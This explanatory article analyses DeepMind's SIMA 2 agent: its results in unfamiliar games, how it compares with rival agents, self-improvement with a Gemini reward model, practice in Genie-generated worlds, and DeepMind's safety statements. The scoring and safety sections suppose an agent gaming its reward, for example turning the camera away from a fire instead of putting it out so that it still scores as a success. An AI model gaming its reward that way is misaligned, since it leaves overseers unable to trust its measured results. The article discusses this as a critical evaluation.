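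ASKA's resemblance to Valheim is not enough to explain SIMA 2's result there, since SIMA 1 had also trained on Valheim and still managed little in ASKA. SIMA 2 probably needed both its gameplay training and Gemini's knowledge. SIMA 1, which had gameplay training but lacked Gemini's knowledge, scored at most 4% in Minecraft, and Gemini models without gameplay training scored no more than 7% in the familiar environments. This evidence is only suggestive, because SIMA 1 differed from SIMA 2 in many other ways and DeepMind reports no test of untrained Gemini in ASKA or Minecraft. Unlike in its 2024 transfer experiment, DeepMind also did not train specialist agents for the two games, so it did not measure how much SIMA 2 would gain from practice on human recordings of them.

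### Twenty minutes of The Gunk

The Gunk is much less like the training games. The player is a scavenger who clears black and red slime from an alien planet with a handheld suction device. The game tells a story in seven chapters rather than leaving the player free to roam, and it looks unusually dark.

A person gave SIMA 2 instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, up to a checkpoint called "Campsite", where the team stopped. SIMA 2 scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of slime. No training game had a suction device like the one in this game, but the screen showed "ABSORB" and "HOLD", and the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

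This is probably the clearest example of SIMA 2 learning a new mechanic from what was on the screen. But the person decided what to do next, so the session shows only that the agent could carry out steps someone else chose in an unfamiliar game. DeepMind doesn't report how many attempts failed or how often instructions were repeated, and the opening of a commercial game usually teaches the controls. The team thinks the agent could have gone further but did not test this.

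### Outside assessments and rival agents

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said previous attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded, and described playing in real time from visual input alone as "hard mode".

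Togelius's point about difficulty suggests that a rate of 65% on short tasks is less modest than it sounds beside AlphaStar's victories over most human StarCraft players, because AlphaStar did not play from the screen. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was more enthusiastic. He told SiliconANGLE that the gains were "extremely impressive" and that the question was when SIMA would surpass humans at problem solving. However, the averages he was responding to come from familiar games and mostly measure how well an agent follows instructions, rather than how well it solves problems.

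Other groups have built agents for many games. *SIMA 2* does not compare its agent with them directly, so their methods are easier to compare than their abilities. *GameWorld* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for game agents, describes two from 2025. Lumine, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, combines perception, reasoning and action in one vision-language model and transfers across 3D open worlds. Game-TARS expresses all its actions as ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. SIMA 2 also uses a single model and keyboard and mouse controls. DeepMind's more distinctive contribution is the emphasis on following a user's instructions and conversing while playing.

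*NitroGen* (2026) used 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, whereas SIMA 2 learned to act in only ten environments. Its developers extracted the players' actions from the videos automatically instead of paying people to record them. In games it had not seen, NitroGen achieved success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than models trained from scratch. Like DeepMind's 2024 comparison with specialists, that figure measures the benefit of training on other games, so it is not comparable to SIMA 2's success rates. NitroGen also maps images to actions without the language instructions that are central to SIMA.

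A newer method needs no human play. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent writes small games, tasks, programs that check for success, and expert players. The experts read the game's hidden state to solve the tasks, but act only through the keyboard and mouse. A second model then learns from recordings of the experts and sees only the screen image. The researchers tested it zero-shot in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, and in games built with Unreal Engine 5. The method could remove one of SIMA's main costs, collecting human play, but it can only produce demonstrations of tasks that a program can specify and check.

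SIMA 2 is no longer among the leading AI systems in Minecraft achievements. The four agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* finished the game without human intervention, though on the Easy setting and with 605 deaths. SIMA 2 was tested on Minecraft tasks such as getting a piece of coal or killing a zombie. But the Argon agents acted through code, which avoids most of the difficulty of Togelius's "hard mode". SIMA 2 remains relevant as an attempt to play from the screen in real time.

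### The claim about robots

DeepMind presents SIMA 2 as a step towards robots. In its announcement, the company describes navigation, tool use and working with others as building blocks for physical assistants, and refers to "a strong path toward application in robotics". The technical report suggests more tentatively that such agents might eventually generalise to the physical world, for example by controlling a robot through a keyboard and mouse. The report includes no tests on real or simulated robots.

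Frederic Besse, an engineer on the project, told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of the world and of what has to be done, and low-level control of parts such as joints and wheels. SIMA 2 is relevant mainly to the high-level part. When it presses a key to walk or clicks on a stone to pick it up, the game controls the character's legs, balance and hands. Its ability to interpret "bring me the hammer" and find a route to the hammer could carry over to a robot, but it hasn't been trained to grip the hammer.

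Even the high-level part is uncertain, because DeepMind says it has not yet solved reliable visual understanding of complex 3D scenes. Togelius was open-minded about the potential for robotics but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton wrote only that the tasks SIMA agents practise "may one day transfer" to real problems.

Meanwhile, DeepMind has made progress with robots by training models for them directly. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced its latest model as a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and language and produces actions. According to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model can control whole humanoid bodies, shifting their balance as they step, squat and bend, which are skills already built into game characters.

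Like DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model, SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model with Gemini at its core, but this similarity isn't evidence that the robot model uses SIMA's data or methods. The Gemini Robotics line is older than SIMA 2, and the SIMA 2 technical report cites two Gemini Robotics papers from earlier in 2025 as comparable work. It is not publicly known whether anything SIMA learned in games has since been used in a DeepMind robot.

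## Learning from its own attempts, generated worlds and the stated safety approach

SIMA 2 could do some things in ASKA without training there, but was far from reliable. For other games, DeepMind had paid people to play and trained the agent on the recordings, but for ASKA it had the agent practise in the game and learn from its own attempts.

### How the practice works

In SIMA 2's earlier reinforcement learning, people suggested most of the tasks and conventional software checked the results. In the newer process, Gemini models do both jobs. The task setter generates instructions, and the reward model scores each attempt from video.

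"Extinguish the campfire" is one of the ASKA tasks that SIMA 2 learned this way. A round of practice would go as follows:

1. The task setter receives the current state of the game and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there. If the character is standing near a lit fire, it might propose "Extinguish the campfire".
2. SIMA 2 tries to do it with the keyboard and mouse.
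3. The reward model compares the video with the instruction and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience. DeepMind trains the next version of the agent on that store, and the new version makes the next attempts.

In DeepMind's experiment, the campfire task came from a fixed list that people had supplied, so the first step did not apply. The other steps were the same.

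The reward model follows a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. An agent that chops down a tree on its way to the campfire should score lower than one that walks straight there. The *SIMA 2* technical report doesn't specify how training uses the scores. For example, the next version of the agent might imitate only the best attempts, or it might learn from both good and bad ones.

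DeepMind needed a model to judge the agent's attempts because ASKA does not report whether a fire is burning. A model that understands video and language can score attempts at any written instruction, though its scores can be wrong.

The task setter runs alongside the agent in the game and can change the task as the situation changes. It can also receive the agent's recent scores and choose more tasks like the ones it is failing. This matters because the agent learns little from tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. If every attempt scores 95, or every attempt scores 5, the scores hardly show which behaviour was better.

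### Results in ASKA

DeepMind first used a fixed list of tasks so that it could compare successive versions of the agent. The tasks included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the workshop hut's menu. For comparison, the team recorded people who had played ASKA for at least several hours, and the reward model scored their attempts too.

The original SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, the agent scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than the human average. It had learned to find unfamiliar objects, such as the rain collector, and to put out the fire.

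These scores are not success rates. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, an agent could pass the threshold and still fail often. For example, six attempts that score 80 and four that score 20 average 56, even though the agent failed 40% of the time. The higher average also does not mean that the agent became better at ASKA than experienced players. The rubric penalises unnecessary actions, and the agent had trained on scores from that rubric, while a person may look around or check the inventory before picking the berries.

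The agent was also tested on the same fixed list of tasks it used for practice. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could improve at those tasks through practice, but not how well it would do on others.

In a second experiment, DeepMind used the full process, including the task setter. The team told the task setter to focus on skills needed to advance in ASKA, such as gathering, crafting, building and using menus. The game's crafting menu differs a lot from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The task setter gave the agent more crafting tasks, and it eventually learned to use the menu.

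A person then guided the trained agent through the early stages of ASKA, one instruction at a time. It got much further than either SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. An appendix to the report lists the minimum steps for summoning a first villager, a central part of the game, but the report does not say that the agent summoned one.

DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the agent improving "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This is accurate for the practice attempts in ASKA, which included no recordings of people playing the game. But people supplied the fixed list of tasks, the judgements used to adjust the rubric, and the gameplay from which SIMA 2 first learned to act.

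### Whether to trust the scores

The main weakness of the fixed-list result is that the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including behavior that the reward model scores highly by mistake. For example, if the model tends to count a fire as extinguished when it has only gone out of view, an agent could raise its score by learning to turn the camera away instead of putting out the fire.

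The problem could be harder to notice because the agent and the reward model are both Gemini models. If both mistake one kind of hut for another, the agent will walk to the wrong hut and still get a good score.

DeepMind had people watch pairs of attempts and choose the better one, then adjusted the rubric until the model's scores agreed with those choices. This makes it less likely that the scores were badly wrong initially. However, the team used only a small set of attempts and does not report how often the model and the people agreed. The comparisons also cannot by themselves justify 50 as the threshold for success, because they show which attempt was better, not whether either succeeded. And an agent that has trained for several rounds may behave in ways that the small set did not include.

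The shelter is better evidence, because looking convincing on video is not enough to build one in ASKA. It shows that training on Gemini's scores produced some real skill. But the agent that built it came from the second experiment, so the shelter does not confirm the scores from the first. DeepMind also does not report the number of trials, and a person chose each step.

Neither check measures how many of the successes on the fixed list a human judge would have accepted. DeepMind could have found out by using human raters, as it did for other games. It already had automatic tests for ASKA, but the report doesn't include the agent's results on them after practice. The report also doesn't cover whether practice in ASKA made the agent worse at other games.

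### What Genie generates

This kind of practice requires environments. DeepMind has to license each commercial game and set it up to run, which limits how many it can use. Its Genie models offer another source of environments.

Genie 3 is a world model, a system that generates what happens next in response to actions. A user supplies a text description or an image, such as a street with a candy store, and then moves around with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 generates the view as the user moves, according to Google's *Project Genie*, whereas an ordinary game engine draws a street that developers have already built. When the user turns a corner, the model has to generate a plausible next street, and it has to reproduce the old one if the user turns back.

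Newly generated scenes are useful for testing an agent because they cannot have appeared in its training data, although Gemini has presumably learned from many pictures of similar streets and forests.

DeepMind began pairing SIMA with Genie before SIMA 2 existed. In December 2024, it tried a SIMA agent in worlds generated by Genie 2 and wrote that Genie 2 could provide "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds" for future agents (Google DeepMind, 2024). DeepMind said those worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, but TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* puts the limit at 20 seconds and adds that Genie 2 did not run in real time.

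In August 2025, DeepMind gave a SIMA agent goals to reach in worlds generated by Genie 3. Genie 3 received the agent's actions but not its goals, so it could not make the test easier by placing the target in the agent's path. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that DeepMind saw such trials as a way to find agents' weaknesses. It also reports that Genie 3 allowed agents only a restricted range of actions, supported sessions of only a few minutes, and could not reliably simulate several agents at once.

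### SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds

DeepMind first placed SIMA 2, without further training, in realistic city and nature scenes generated by Genie 3, and it managed to walk to the places and objects that users named. The announcement calls this "an unprecedented level of adaptability". The technical report calls it a "proof-of-concept", which fits the evidence better because DeepMind shows selected examples and gives no success rate.

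The team then had SIMA 2 practise in generated city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and kept generated nature scenes for testing, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also outscored the original SIMA 2 on most tasks in the nature scenes, where it had not practised.

This is a better test of general learning than the fixed list in ASKA, because the agent had to use what it learned in places where it had not trained. The gains are harder to interpret. They are measured in points on the reward model's scale, so a 25-point rise could turn a failure into a success, say from 35 to 60, or could still fall short of success, say from 10 to 35. The agent improved on most of the test tasks, but on the rest it did no better or did worse. The reward model again supplied both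 the training signal and the results, this time with no separate check comparable to the shelter.

It is also unclear what carried over from the city to the forest. The agent may have become better at searching for things and stopping when it found them, which would be useful anywhere. But Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes, so the agent may partly have become used to how Genie's worlds look and respond to the controls. Testing the trained agent in an ordinary game would help separate these explanations, but the report includes no such test.

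Jeff Clune, a member of the SIMA team, suggested in 2019 that an agent might keep learning indefinitely if it could practise in any type of environment, and that a neural network could generate those environments. This is the team's larger aim, and the report presents the Genie 3 experiment as a first, preliminary example of it.

The experiment is far from that aim. It used a small set of tasks, mostly navigation, in worlds that lasted only a few minutes. DeepMind gave the trained agent an hour to build its shelter in ASKA, which is too long a task for such worlds. An agent also cannot learn to craft an axe in a world where it can do little besides move around.

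### Whether Genie 4 removes these limits

DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. Its features include sound, more advanced physics, natural human movement and steering by Gemini models, according to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). Users can also add people or objects and change the weather while a world is running (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

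Longer sessions would matter more for SIMA, but the published time limits conflict. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. That implies a limit of one minute for Genie 3, whereas The Decoder gives a few minutes. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction. Some of these figures may describe how long a scene stays consistent and others how long a session can last. By any of them, Genie 4 worlds don't last nearly long enough for an hour of building.

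The other limits also largely remain. According to the product page, details can drift as a session goes on, and interactions among several independent agents are still a research problem. In the demonstrations, users move and turn the camera with the keyboard and mouse but make other changes by typing prompts. If an agent typed "the campfire goes out", it would edit the world without learning how to put out a fire.

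Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the user's description of the world includes it. SIMA 2 relied on on-screen text in unfamiliar games, so generated worlds are currently a poor place to practise reading it.

Live editing could help with training, for example by letting a task setter add a new object as soon as the agent finds the old one. The product page describes no such experiment and mentions SIMA only under future applications, as an example of an agent that could learn skills in generated worlds. Its example of current research with an agent involves robots. Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while simulating the scene.

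### What DeepMind has said about safety

In 2024, DeepMind presented simulation as a safer place for research on agents. Abi Raad and colleagues pointed out that if an agent crashes a spaceship in a video game, the researchers can just restart it. But they warned that an agent might still learn violent behaviour or stereotypes from a game's content, and that someone might still misuse the resulting system.

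The first of these risks comes directly from SIMA 1's training on recordings of human play. The team's precautions included choosing games without extreme violence or biases, setting "red-lines", continuing to evaluate safety and keeping the agent in a closed setting. The team ran the games in a secure part of Google's cloud. The chosen games still included hunting, fighting and a goat that wreaks havoc, so the selection limited what the agent could learn from the worst content, but the agent could still do harm within its games.

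The 2025 statement shifts the emphasis to SIMA 2's ability to improve itself, where DeepMind says its commitment to responsible development particularly applies. DeepMind says the SIMA team worked with its Responsible Development and Innovation Team. It also says it released SIMA 2 as a limited research preview, with early access for a small group of academics and game developers, to gather feedback and better understand the risks and how to reduce them.

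The statement does not explain what might go wrong with self-improvement. SIMA 2's practice changes only how it behaves. DeepMind's researchers choose its training method, rubric and reward model, so the agent does not redesign itself, although the term "self-improvement" can suggest that.

Even so, the concern is reasonable. Developers can inspect and filter recordings before training an agent on them, as DeepMind did, but they have much less idea in advance of what an agent will learn from experience it generates itself. An error in the reward model can also grow stronger with each round. In a game, the result might be an agent that turns the camera away from a fire. A robot trained the same way could cause damage that restarting can't undo, so the 2024 argument from simulation would not cover the robotics applications DeepMind hopes for.

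DeepMind has published little that would let outsiders judge its precautions for SIMA 2. The technical report contains a short safety statement much like the one in the announcement, and its appendices cover skill categories, further demonstrations and the practice in ASKA. The report includes no red lines, safety test results, or limits on what the agent may practise or how long it may train itself.

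DeepMind's safety statement for Genie 4 is somewhat more specific. It says the company tested whether the model would generate harmful or malicious content, and that all the model's video and audio carry an invisible watermark, SynthID, but it too gives no test results. Access to the Genie models has widened beyond research previews. Google opened Genie 3 to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States through Project Genie. Genie 4 went to trusted testers first, and on 18 November 2026, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible Ultra subscribers. The product page also lists Genie 4 as available to developers through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio.
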